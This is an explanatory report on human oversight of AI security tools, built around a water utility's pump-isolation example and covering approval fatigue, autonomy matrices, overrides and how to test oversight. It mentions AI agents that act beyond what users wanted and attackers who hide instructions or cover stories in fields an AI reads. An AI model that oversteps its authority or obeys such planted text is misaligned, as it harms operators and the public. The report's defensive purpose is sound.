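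Letting the tool isolate the pump can be expensive even when it is the better choice. At €20,000 per isolation, about 50 false alerts a month would cost about €1 million. Halving the false alerts would save about €500,000 a month.

### What the calculation leaves out

An attacker who knows that the tool isolates a pump after a suspicious login can trigger an isolation on purpose, without breaking into the pump's controller. One suspicious login at each of 30 sites could cut the control room off from all of them. The formula treats these logins as real attacks, and it assumes that isolating a pump during a real attack does no harm. A company that lets the tool act alone should therefore limit how many pumps the tool may isolate in an hour without human approval. The limit also helps when the tool makes mistakes, since needlessly isolating two pumps at once may do far more than twice the harm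 of isolating one if the second is the backup for the first.

The result also depends on sums of money that few companies know. If an unstopped attack did €1 million of harm, the threshold would fall to about €17,800, and the tool should get human approval before isolating even the €20,000 pump. *Survivor* (2019), a system for choosing responses to intrusions, uses words such as "low" and "high" because its designers assumed that most users would lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. Such words are easier to agree on, but they don't show how close a decision is.

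The tool usually has more than two options. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tested automated defenders, assumes that restricting a machine's outside connections does half as much damage to its availability as shutting it down. The water company could similarly block the remote session while leaving the controllers connected to the control room. If full isolation cost €60,000 and blocking the session cost €30,000, the tool should ask before isolating the controllers but could block the session without asking, provided that blocking stopped the intruder equally well.

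The formula also assumes that the company chooses only once, when the alert arrives, but in practice evidence keeps coming in. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) treats intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem, in which a defender keeps watching until the evidence justifies a response. Its strategies can determine when to trigger an automated response or alert a human operator. A tool could use this approach to watch the 02:10 session for another minute before doing either.

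### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to what they approve because a system asks them too often. The largest measurements of it come from software developers using AI agents that edit files and run commands, often after asking permission.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone proves little. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

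Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify replacing most approvals with the classifier. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's own account of the classifier, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

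Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched off approvals, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust in the AI.

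Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in a separate Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work alone more often but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the agent work.

Habitual approval at the water company would raise a, the chance that the operator confirms a false alarm. If the operator confirmed 86.4% of false alarms, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, waiting for review would cost about €193,800 per alert for the €200,000 pump. That is slightly more than letting the tool act at once. Approving everything would be worse, because the company would bear the cost of every needless isolation and also lose about €22,200 per alert to attacks that succeeded during the delay.

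An operator with one site is probably more likely to slip into dismissing alerts than into approving them. The operator with 30 sites gets about 52 alerts a day, which is closer to the developers' situation.

Fewer and better requests for approval should help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A SOC could likewise ask an analyst to approve one containment plan for a whole incident rather than the action on each machine in turn. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an area closed off from everything else, cut the number of requests by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But a sandbox protects users only if someone has set it up correctly, and a pump that supplies a town can't run in one.

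### Actions approved in advance

A pre-authorised action is one that people have approved beforehand for stated conditions, so the AI does not need to ask each time. Security teams have long worked this way with ordinary software. ASD's ACSC describes predefined "playbooks" that set the action for a given event, such as isolating the source of an attack, and regards them as a complement to human responders. CISA advises companies to make sure their alerts work properly before automating responses to them, according to Petri's *CISA Releases Strategic Guidance to Strengthen SIEM and SOAR Deployment*. Otherwise, every false alert at the water company would trigger an isolation.

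*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to apply such decisions. The system checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and sends the rest to a person. The water company might forbid the tool to reload a controller's program and permit it to end any remote session that is missing from the maintenance schedule. It might also let the tool isolate one tank-filling pump at night if the tank is at least half full. To check the tank's level, the tool would need access to more than network records.

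Pre-authorisation lets engineers think about the pumps during the day, when they can consult each other, instead of at 02:10. But it works only if they are willing to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

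The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than the group that had to review every action, by about 20 percentage points. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that their group let through. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules, and its participants were not security staff. Still, a water company that writes "ask the operator" beside every action has only left those decisions for operators to make later, including on the night shift.

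Conditions also go out of date, because companies replace pumps and vendors update models. A time-limited grant ends the AI's authority on a fixed date unless someone renews it. To decide whether to renew it, staff have to review what the tool did. This review comes too late to prevent a harmful isolation, but it gives people time to examine the evidence and notice patterns, such as a tool that always mistakes one contractor for an intruder. It should also include a sample of sessions that the tool let pass, so that the company can find missed intrusions as well as false alarms.

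### The Security Autonomy Matrix

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, August 2026) offers a table for recording which security actions an AI may take alone. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner known for the malware analysis toolkit REMnux, argues that without such a record, a team has to reconstruct what its AI may do from software settings and people's memories. He cites a survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

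Each row of the matrix covers one kind of security work. Zeltser sorts the AI's actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class one of five levels of autonomy:

- Manual: a person does everything.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts once a person approves.
- Conditional: the AI acts alone within set limits.
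- Independent: the AI acts alone and people check afterwards.

In a shorter account for the training organisation SANS, he calls the step from supervised to conditional the biggest jump, because conditional is the first level at which the AI can act without approval for each action.

One of his sample rows covers the isolation of office computers and servers:

| Decision | Zeltser's entry |
|---|---|
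| Work | Isolating machines after a detection |
| Autonomy | Reading data: independent. Isolating a machine: supervised |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, or the on-call incident lead after hours |
| Gate (where a person can intervene) | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident lead approves any server and any group of more than five workstations |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The AI could isolate a machine the business needs, so each isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can reconnect the machine within minutes |
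| Reasons to reconsider | After two false isolations in a quarter, approval stays or returns. After a quarter of accurate ones, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident on high-confidence detections. The row also expires on a set date |

When a row expires, any authority above "supervised" drops to that level until the accountable person renews it. The work continues, but someone has to approve every action, which is a strong incentive to renew. A major change to the AI model also requires a review of the decision to grant authority, because that decision was based on the old model.

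Zeltser bases the choice of level on how much damage a wrong action could do and whether people can undo it before the damage spreads. This works well for pumps, but his rule for sorting actions into classes fits them less well. He counts an action as a write if the AI can reverse every change itself, and as a delete if it can't. Isolating a laptop is a write because the AI can reconnect it. But if the AI isolates a remote pumping station by cutting the station's only connection, it may be unable to reach the station to reverse the change. Even if it can reconnect the controllers, that won't repair a pipe that burst in the meantime.

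His example route to more autonomy would also need stricter evidence at the water company. The tool handles about six real attacks a quarter. A tool that was wrong a third of the time would still get all six decisions right about 9% of the time, so one clean quarter is a weak reason to let it act alone. The company could enlarge the sample by adding recorded attacks to the test.

Zeltser warns that an attacker can hide instructions in text that the AI reads, and recommends that a human approve costly or irreversible actions when this is possible. Security tools constantly read text from attackers, including usernames and file names. In Canale's simulation, language models dismissed more attacks when such fields contained cover stories. The matrix is a proposal, and Zeltser presents no test of whether companies that use it make fewer mistakes. Its main value is probably that someone has to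 put a name and a date beside each permission.

### What analysts want

Both Zeltser's matrix and the earlier framework of Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) assume that SOCs benefit from several degrees of autonomy between fully manual and fully automatic, but analysts may not like these intermediate degrees. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts about two stages of incident response and found that they preferred either entirely human or fully automated handling over a mixture. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that staff accept it.

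The survey measured preferences, and people can perform well under an arrangement they dislike. But the analysts may be right to dislike approving a machine's proposals all night. The work carries responsibility but is mostly dull, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that people do it badly. A company could respect their preference by assigning each action entirely to the tool or to the operator. The tool would end suspicious sessions by itself, while the operator would investigate threats to the hospital's pump, starting from the session log instead of a proposal by the tool. This would take more of the operator's time, so it suits decisions that are rare and high-stakes.

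### The machine-speed argument

Many people in the security industry argue that defence must run at machine speed because attacks do. The idea is older than today's AI. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) attributed the gap between detection and response mostly to manual intervention. The full argument needs four premises: attacks move at machine speed, people cannot respond before the harm is done, AI can choose the right response, and a needless response does less harm than a late one. If all four are true, AI should respond without waiting for approval.

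Some attacks do move that fast, but many intruders wait for weeks or months. The most urgent warnings come from companies that sell defences. Levi Gundert of Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, said defenders had six to 12 months before they would be "absolutely overwhelmed", in a Mastercard article on the August 2026 Black Hat security conference. Security leaders at the same conference agreed that AI was speeding up attacks but still called for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026).

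Whether people are too slow depends on the equipment, and companies can slow attacks down. Forrester's *Chasing AI Won't Save You From Ignoring Endpoint Security* recommends familiar measures such as dividing networks into separate parts and giving each user and program only the access it needs. These measures make human review more useful by lowering q, the chance that harm comes before the decision.

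The evidence is weakest for the premise that AI can choose the right response. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, while a human who reviewed every alert stopped 32 at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automation needed 6 reviews a day instead of 76, but 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. That share would be much higher in most real organisations, which face far fewer attacks than the dozens a day in Canale's simulated company of 200 people. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of high-confidence cases in which a mistake could do limited damage. The research firm ISG adds that AI can recommend changes to a system without accounting for what depends on it. For example, a tool might detect an attack on a controller but have no record that the controller runs a hospital's pump.

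The last premise, that a needless response does less harm than a late one, is often true in an office. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris, 2008) assumes that false alarms do much less harm than missed attacks. At the water company, though, false alerts outnumber real ones by 26 to 1. With the example's figures, acting at once does less harm overall only if an unstopped attack does at least 56 times as much harm as a needless isolation. Ending a remote session easily passes this test, but cutting off a hospital's pump probably does not.

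Operators of fast automated tools also need a fast way to stop them. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. A tool that acts within seconds could isolate all 30 sites before most of these organisations had stopped it.

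## How override works and how it fails

The water company needs other controls besides a fast way to stop the tool. A person overrides the AI by replacing its decision with another one, before, during or after the AI acts. The EU AI Act requires several kinds of override for systems it classes as high-risk.

### Five powers

| Power | At the water company | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard a recommendation | The operator leaves the pump controllers connected | A tool that waits for approval |
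| Replace a decision | The operator blocks the remote session instead of isolating the controllers | A control for the alternative |
| Interrupt an action | The operator halts the tool after it has isolated 4 of 30 sites | An action slow enough to interrupt |
| Reverse an action | The operator reconnects the controllers | A working route to them, and a record of the old settings |
| Take over by hand | A technician runs the pump from the panel beside it | Someone on site who knows how |

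A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons lets the operator reject the tool's proposal but not replace it with another action. At 02:10 the best response may be to block the remote session and leave the controllers connected, but the operator can only choose between two worse options.

An operator can interrupt only a series of actions, because cutting a single connection takes less than a second. If the tool were isolating 30 sites at one a minute, an operator who pressed stop after four minutes would keep 26 connected. Before an operator reverses an isolation, someone has to investigate, because reconnecting the controllers while the intruder is still on the network would let the intruder control the pumps again. Taking over by hand needs the most preparation.

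### When nobody answers

The night operator may be asleep, on another call or dealing with a burst pipe. A tool that asks for approval therefore needs a rule for whether to act or keep waiting when no one answers.

The cost calculation used earlier can help to set the rule. Suppose nobody has answered by the time an operator would normally have decided. On the earlier figures, 30% of real attacks have done their harm by then, so isolating the controllers can prevent only the other 70%. With a 3.7% chance that the alert is real and €2 million of harm from an unstopped attack, the tool should isolate the pump if a needless isolation costs less than

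0.037/0.963 × 0.7 × €2 million ≈ €54,000

The earlier threshold for acting without asking was €35,500, so there are three ranges:

| Cost of a needless isolation | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Under €35,500 | Isolate the pump at once |
| €35,500 to €54,000 | Ask, and isolate the pump if nobody answers |
| Over €54,000 | Ask, and keep trying to reach someone |

During a campaign that raised the chance of a real attack to 28%, both thresholds would be about ten times as high.

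An attacker can also keep the operator from answering, for example by tying up the operator's phone or flooding the queue with false alarms. If the tool acts when no one answers, the attacker can use it to disconnect pumps. If it waits, the attacker gains time. An hourly limit on isolations without approval reduces the danger of disconnected pumps, and a second person on call reduces the danger of delay. If two people each miss one call in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred, provided that they miss calls for unrelated reasons and not because of a shared problem such as a failed phone network.

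### Why stopping is not always safe

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can be left without causing harm. For an office laptop that is usually "off". Pumps differ:

- A pump that fills a storage tank can be off while the tank has enough water. If the tank holds 300 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, this state is safe for at most six hours.
- A pump that supplies a hospital may have to keep running at its last setting.
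- A sewage pump that stops may cause a flood.
- A pump that adds chlorine has to match the flow of water. If it stops alone, customers get untreated water, and if it runs alone, the chlorine builds up.

The company's engineers have to choose a safe state for each pump in advance and work out how to reach it and how long it will remain safe. A pump that can safely be off may still damage the pipes if it stops too suddenly.

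Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the same problem in process plants, where automatic controls had replaced much of the operators' manual work. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, cannot be shut down and must be stabilised instead. People can do this if the process tolerates several minutes' delay while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that a process should not be built if engineers cannot provide such a response and failure would be unacceptable.

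A "stop" button for the AI, as opposed to the pump, could cancel one pending isolation, suspend the tool's actions at one site or all 30, or shut down the tool completely. None of these reconnects a controller that the tool has already isolated. An operator who shut down the whole tool to save one pump would also lose its warnings about the other 29 sites, perhaps during an attack. The company should therefore provide separate controls for suspending the tool's actions and switching off its detection, and label each with the sites it affects.

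### Quick to withdraw, slow to repair

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers. The update was routine and automatic, and no AI decided to send it, but the incident shows that a mistake can take much longer to repair than to make. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It triggered a memory error that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

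CrowdStrike restored a good version of the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Its alert to customers that day, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), said that unaffected computers needed no action and that computers coming online after 05:27 would be safe. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did little for computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the good version, so staff had to delete the bad file by hand. Customers brought many systems back within hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so customers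 had repaired nearly all of the computers by then.

The water company could have a similar problem if its tool mistakenly isolated all 30 sites. The operator might cancel the order within a minute, but if the tool had cut the only connection to ten of the sites, someone would have to drive to each one. At 90 minutes a visit, a single technician would need 15 hours.

The company can shorten this by giving each station a second connection that the tool cannot cut. It can also make the tool isolate a few stations and check the effects before continuing, although this gives a real intruder more time at the remaining stations. A third option is a timer at each station that restores the connection after an hour unless someone extends the isolation. The timer reverses a mistaken isolation even if nobody can reach the station, but a patient intruder could wait out the hour. It suits stations where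 a needless isolation would be expensive and an intruder could do little harm.

An override should also not depend on the system it overrides. If the stop button is a command on the tool's own screen, it may fail when the tool crashes or an attacker cuts the network. A switch beside the pump works in both cases, provided its signal does not pass through the compromised controller. Bainbridge reported a 1977 suggestion that plants should wire the main process displays directly to the equipment and use computer displays only for details. This is still good advice for a control room that may lose its computers during an attack.

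### Taking over by hand

If an attack disables the controllers, staff may have to run the pumps manually, as many utilities did for long periods after the attacks of July 2026. Under official guidance on AI in operational technology, companies should keep a way to run the plant without the AI. The staff who take over need manual skill and an accurate understanding of what the plant is doing, and automation can weaken both.

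Bainbridge described studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and then overcorrected. Since physical skills deteriorate without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may control it like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual in an emergency, because something is already wrong with the plant.

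Operators also need time to understand the state of the process. Those who controlled it manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. The water company allows 12 minutes for reviewing the alert, and an operator who took that long to prepare would not be ready to run the pumps before the time ran out. An operator who has to act sooner must rely on very little information.

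Watching the automation all night does not solve this problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Requiring them to write down readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For instance, a controller may keep the pressure normal by running a worn pump faster and faster until the pump fails.

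Bainbridge's paper argues mainly from earlier research and experience. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of the problem. They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI that gives advice based on stored rules, and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Their awareness most likely fell because they had shifted from actively working on the task to passively processing information. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

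This suggests that an operator who investigates some sessions without help will take over more quickly than one who only approves proposals. The evidence is tentative because an experimental navigation task is very different from running a pumping station at night. The experiment also examined awareness in the minutes around a failure, so it cannot show how fast manual skill fades over years.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Operators sometimes arrange their own practice. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch to manual control.

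The water company could let staff practise running one tank-filling pump by hand while the tank is nearly full, when a clumsy adjustment would do little harm. They should practise without the tool's screens, which may be unavailable during an attack. Bainbridge warned that classroom instruction without practical exercises does not last, and that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training because people so rarely have to intervene.

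### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, the system tells one to climb and the other to descend.

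BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
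| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then made matters worse by reporting that the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left.

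Either the controller or TCAS alone could probably have prevented the collision. BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the investigators also concluded the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. Once TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend, the controller's order was the wrong one for the Tupolev to follow. The controller couldn't know that, because TCAS did not automatically send its instructions to controllers.

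The crews had no clear rule for contradictory orders. The description of TCAS in the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, but the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug, the international rules changed in November 2003. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, states that pilots must obey TCAS instructions at once, even when they contradict air traffic control.

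Giving the automation the last word makes sense in this case because the pilots have seconds to react, TCAS has a narrow task, and it coordinates both aircraft. The water company's tool differs because about 96 of every 100 alerts are false and the tool may have no information that the fire service needs water. But the company still needs to decide in advance whose order applies. Suppose the tool isolates pump A because pump B can supply the hospital, while a manager who has not heard about this orders an engineer to shut down pump B. Each decision is safe alone, but together they cut off the hospital. Everyone who can give orders about the pumps therefore needs to see what the tool has done, and the controls could block the shutdown of a backup pump that is in use.

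The controller in Zurich also had much less support than he realised. He was alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him, without getting through. The maintenance had also removed the visual collision warning from his screens. He did not know the warning was missing, and the screens did not indicate it.

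Crews can also lose a protection without noticing. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, examined 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. On 696 of them, TCAS was set to warn of traffic without telling pilots how to avoid it. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The display still showed surrounding aircraft, so it would have looked much as usual.

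The water company's tool could have the same weakness if it acted alone at some sites and only made recommendations at others. An operator who mixed up the two kinds of site might wait for an isolation that the tool could only recommend. The screen should show what the tool can do at each site and whether its connections to the controllers and the operator's phone are working.

### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

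A correct override can also fail because other people act on the original alert, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. A school is not critical infrastructure, but an alert about an intruder at a waterworks could pass through a similar chain of cameras, reviewers, managers and police.

The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. Trained safety staff in a central office review each alert and either cancel it or notify the police. Principals and others receive the alerts only for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

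| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert about a student |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Reviewers cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of crisps. The state's inspector general for education investigated and found that the system had reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand, not just to the bag, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. A company spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit.

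Human reviewers cancelled the false alarm within about two minutes, but the cancellation went out as a separate text message. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could easily hide the new message. According to the inspector's report, the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and a police official had helped cancel it. Even so, the officers sent to the school were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. An unconfirmed computer alert had become a human report, much as a chatbot's mistake had become an ordinary-looking intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The inspector also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials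 say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The inspector recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training may help, but changing the alert would probably help more. If the picture on the principal's phone had been replaced by the word "cancelled", the principal would not have needed to remember a procedure or notice a second message. Sending fewer alerts would also help. Thousands had gone out since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police.

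At the water company, the night operator might cancel a proposed isolation at 02:22 after reaching the engineer. A manager who had received the alert at 02:10 might still call the police or order a treatment works to close its intake. The cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and someone has to phone anyone who may already be acting on it. A report to the police should also state whether a person has confirmed the AI's finding.

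### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override can replace a good decision with a bad one, and some researchers doubt that people should have the last word. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator and then asking the operator to check them. The computer may weigh too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, in which case the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. She also cited a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

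Overrides have helped in some cases and done harm in others. Judges who rejected an algorithm's advice raised detention rates. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes, and the Patriot crew could have saved the British jet by holding its fire.

The largest measurement comes from aviation. Michalski and Drozdowski used radar data from nine million flight hours to examine how pilots responded to 1,176 TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. Their separate article, *What's going on up there?*, classifies only 38% of the instructions as followed and 58% as ignored or flown against. Pilots did much better by 12 seconds after the instruction, but they still flew almost a third incorrectly. The vertical distance between the aircraft grew when pilots followed the instructions and shrank when they did not.

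Some of this is slowness rather than disobedience. Pilots have five seconds to react, so a pilot who is climbing when TCAS instructs a descent can respond on time and still fail the test at eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allowed for reaction time and the limits of the aircraft. But slowness cannot explain why some pilots moved in the opposite direction. Such reactions reached 22%, according to FlightGlobal. It also reports that about half of pilots did not climb or descend as fast as instructed, even though the analysis allowed a "generous" margin. The study did not examine why. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Eurocontrol acknowledges that the data cannot directly show whether safety suffered.

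The evidence is good enough to conclude that an override is not always a safeguard. It supports strict limits on overrides where the system is reliable, the decision takes seconds and the person has no information that the system lacks. The water company's operator is in a different position because they can phone the engineer and get information that the tool doesn't have.

Whether the operator's overrides help also depends on how much it costs to isolate a pump needlessly. Suppose the operator has time to veto the tool's decision to isolate a pump. There are about 26 false alarms for every real attack. If a needless isolation costs €20,000, vetoing all 26 saves €520,000, while vetoing the isolation that would stop a real attack costs €2 million. An operator who vetoed every false alarm would therefore still do more harm than good if they also vetoed more than about 26% of the isolations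 that would stop real attacks. If a needless isolation costs €200,000, vetoing the 26 false alarms saves €5.2 million, so even an operator who vetoed everything would reduce the total loss.

The company could therefore let the operator veto isolation of the expensive pump without evidence, but require evidence, such as a confirmed call to the engineer, for the cheap one. It could also replace the permanent veto with a ten-minute hold. If the operator had not found an explanation for the session by then, the tool would propose the isolation again and report what the session had done in the meantime.

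## How to test whether oversight works

Counting overrides does not show whether oversight works, because an override can improve a decision or spoil it. Suppose a company records that its overseer overrides 2% of an AI's decisions. The overseer may have caught every error if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but has missed at least four in five errors if the AI is wrong 10% of the time.

A high override rate doesn't show that oversight works either. A good operator at the water company would reject about 96% of the tool's proposals, but an operator who rejected proposals at random could have the same override rate and dismiss nearly every attack. To tell good oversight from bad, someone has to know which of the AI's decisions were wrong.

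### What to measure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The most direct test would compare the harm with and without an overseer. The water company sees about 23 attacks a year, which is too few for such a comparison, and it cannot leave pumps unprotected to create one. It has to rely on measures closer to the operator's daily work:

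| Measure | How the water company could take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted AI errors caught | Put proposals with known right answers into the queue | Planted errors may be easier or more frequent than real ones |
| Time to intervene | Time each case from the alert until the pump is in the chosen state | An average leaves out the slowest cases |
| Success in manual drills | Have a technician run a pump without the controller or the tool | People prepare for a drill they expect |
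| Quality of recorded reasons | Have a reviewer grade the operator's notes | People can write a good reason after deciding on a poor one |

The company should measure the time to intervene from when the alert arrives, not when the operator opens it, so that the measure includes time in the queue. It should then count how many cases exceeded the time budget for that pump, because even with a median of 12 minutes, one review in ten could take 40.

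A manual drill needs a pass mark that the company sets beforehand, such as reaching the pump within 90 minutes and keeping the pressure within limits for an hour. Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of handover to manual control as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Catching the AI's errors is harder, and getting the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone is the hardest. A company that passes its drills may therefore still have operators who approve bad proposals from the AI.

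Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting oversight, in which overseers record the rationale for their decisions so that others can audit them. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it exposed gaps in oversight. In hiring, for example, two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not test whether writing down reasons leads to better decisions. The reviewer should grade each note without knowing how the case turned out. At the water company, "looked suspicious" would get a low grade, while "called the engineer at 02:16 on the number in our records, no answer, no repair on the schedule" would get a high one. Writing notes also takes time, and two extra minutes per alert would cut the number an operator can handle from 5 an hour to about 4.3.

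According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning, and most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Skill and readiness to object

An operator who catches fewer planted errors than before may have become worse at recognising them or less willing to object to anything. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

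In this model, every output gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look more wrong than sound outputs on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from two rates:

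d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

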